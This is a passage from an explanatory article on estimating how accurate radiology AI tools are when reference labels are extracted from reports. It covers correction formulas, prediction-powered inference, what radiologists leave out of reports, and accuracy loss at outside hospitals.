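corrected sensitivity = (*g* × *Sp* − *b*) / (*e* − *N* × (1 − *Sp*))

where *N* is the number of scans, *e* the number of positive labels, *g* the number of scans the tool marked, *b* the number it marked that have a negative label, and *Sp* the labels' specificity. At hospital B, the tool marked 925 scans, of which 483.25 have a negative label. The result is (925 × 0.97 − 483.25) / (760 − 300) = 414 / 460 = 0.90.

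The formula gives an accurate sensitivity only if the specificity put into it is accurate. With hospital A's specificity of 0.99, it gives a sensitivity of 0.66 for hospital B. Even a local estimate of specificity can be too imprecise. Suppose a radiologist checks 300 scans without a bleed and finds nine false positive labels. The labels' estimated specificity is then 0.97, with an interval from 0.94 to 0.98. The formula gives a sensitivity of about 0.71 at the upper end of that interval, and a sensitivity above 1, which is impossible, for any specificity below 0.965.

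In simulations, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021, *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*) found that this formula was accurate when errors were independent, but could give impossible values when prevalence was below 10% or above 90%. It failed when errors were correlated. The result also depends on the formula. In one clinical dataset, the Staquet formula corrected a test's sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.89, while a competing formula corrected it to 0.50.

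### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines many machine labels with a few human ones, and doesn't need the sensitivity or specificity of the labels. It starts from the average of the machine labels, then adds the average difference between human and machine on a random sample that both have labelled. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula as

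estimate = λ × (mean machine label on the other scans) + mean of (human label − λ × machine label) on the sample

where λ (lambda) sets how much weight the machine labels get. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the machine labels are biased.

At hospital B, the machine labels put a bleed in 7.6% of scans. A radiologist reads a random sample and finds bleeds in 5.0% of it, where the machine labels have 7.6%. With λ = 1, the correction is therefore −2.6 points and the estimate is 5.0%. To get the tool's sensitivity, the hospital estimates the share of all scans that have a bleed and were marked by the tool, then divides it by the share that have a bleed. The correction moves the first share from 4.4% to 4.5%, so the estimated sensitivity is 4.5 / 5.0 = 0.90. In practice the sample would differ a little from the archive, and the confidence interval has to reflect that.

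Skipping the human-labeled sample is risky. In every application tested in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, confidence intervals based on machine predictions alone missed the true value.

As a rule of thumb, the share of human labels the method saves is the square of the correlation between the machine and human labels. For estimating how common bleeds are, that is about 78% at hospital A and 57% at hospital B. For estimating the tool's sensitivity, a similar calculation gives only about 35% and 16%, because a scan that was wrongly labeled as a bleed and that the tool did not flag looks the same as a bleed the tool missed. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for planning the sample.

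A hospital interested in sensitivity should therefore have its radiologists read a larger share of the scans with positive labels and weight the results accordingly. Stratified prediction-powered inference, a version of the method, suits this design. It groups the scans by machine label and chooses a separate λ for each group, as *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes.

The human readings also have to come from the hospital under study. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the human-labelled sample differs from the rest of the data. They prefer an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula, which tolerates a change in prevalence but still needs the labels' sensitivity and specificity. Because the specificity differs between hospitals A and B, neither method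 can use readings from A to correct the score at B.

### Limits of reports as truth

These methods remove extraction errors, but human readers who check only the report text will repeat the radiologist's errors and omissions.

Radiologists miss findings, so judging an AI tool against their reports can count its correct detections as errors. In *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, an AI tool read 4,946 emergency head CTs, and a specialist reviewed the scans where it disagreed with the written report. Of 267 bleeds, the reports had missed 29 and the tool 33. If the reports had been the answer key, the 29 bleeds that only the tool found would have counted as false alarms, and its measured sensitivity would have changed little, from 0.88 to 0.86. These figures exclude bleeds that both missed.

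Radiologists also leave out findings that don't matter to the doctor who ordered the scan. In *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues, 2026), radiologists reviewed 2,160 chest X-ray studies from the Boston hospital and found an enlarged heart in 1,080. Only 14 of those were positive in the public labels, which rule-based programs had extracted from the reports. In 95% of the missed cases, the report did not describe the heart's size as abnormal, so a better language model reading the reports would have missed them too. Measured against the public labels, a perfect detector of enlarged hearts would have had a precision of 1.3% on these studies.

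That sample was unusual, with 1,998 of the 2,160 studies labeled "No Finding", so the figure doesn't apply to the whole collection. But the problem occurs elsewhere too. *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020) compared report labels with images for 500 cases. The labels rarely included findings that were absent from the images, but they missed many that were present, mostly because the reports did not mention them. Omission also varies by finding. Of the knee MRI reports studied in *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026), 94% stated whether the medial meniscus (a pad of cartilage) was abnormal, but only 14% stated whether the joint lining was inflamed.

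Once the tool is in use, radiologists may see its result before they write their reports. Flanders and colleagues list this as a limitation, since every radiologist in their study had access to the tool's results. If the tool points out a faint bleed, the radiologist is more likely to report it, and the label extracted from the report then agrees with the tool. If the tool misses a bleed, the radiologist may miss it too. Both effects raise the measured sensitivity. Before buying, a hospital can avoid them by running the tool on older scans whose reports predate it. After installation, the hospital needs some radiologists to read a random sample of scans without the tool.

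### Training image classifiers on extracted labels

Extracted labels can also be used to build an imaging tool. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development*, researchers used GPT-4o's labels from German reports to train classifiers for collarbone, elbow and thumb X-rays at Aachen. They tested the labels and the classifiers on Aachen's data and on 300 patients per body part from Cologne.

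| | Aachen | Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| Labels correct | 98.6–99.0% | 98.1–98.6% |
| Reports with every label correct | 74–86% | 71–74% |
| Reports with uncertain wording that GPT-4o detected | 71 of 125 | 76 of 113 |
| Elbow classifier, average AUROC | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The ranges cover the three body parts. The team trained each classifier twice, once counting uncertain labels as present and once as absent, and found no significant difference between the two versions. It also found no significant difference between the two hospitals, though many findings had few positive cases. The AUROC for any collarbone fracture was 0.95 at Aachen and 0.91 at Cologne. For thumb fractures, it was 0.70 at Aachen and 0.62 at Cologne.

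A medical student, supervised by a senior radiologist, corrected GPT-4o's answers in the test sets, so the extraction errors mostly affected training. The study had no comparison classifier trained on human labels, and the paper acknowledges that the effect of mislabelling "remains unaccounted for".

Labels for a rare finding can be accurate overall and still have low precision, so high accuracy does not show that they are good enough for judging an imaging tool. A classifier may learn well enough from such labels if the errors are random, but the labels would be a poor reference standard for testing it.

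### Imaging tools at outside hospitals

Hospitals have good reason to test imaging tools locally, because accuracy often falls at a new site. In 2018, Zech and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, performance was significantly lower at outside hospitals. The classifiers could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than others, so they may have used the hospital as a shortcut. In 2022, a systematic review by Yu, Mohajer and Eng covered 86 algorithms for radiological diagnosis. On outside data, 70 of them did worse, and 21 lost 0.10 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

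More recent evidence from commercial tools is mixed. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that Aidoc's clot detector agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans at Northwell Health, and on 93.75% of positive scans. A bleed detector in *Real World Performance Evaluation* (2025) did worse in routine use than in the tests that supported its US clearance, which had shown 93.6% sensitivity and 92.3% specificity. It was weakest on small and chronic bleeds. The study's keywords include large language models. If a model extracted the reference labels from reports, errors in those labels could explain part of the loss in sensitivity.

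Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). Hospitals therefore usually have to check the tools themselves. If a hospital finds a drop in a tool's sensitivity at its own site, it should read a sample of the images before blaming the tool.
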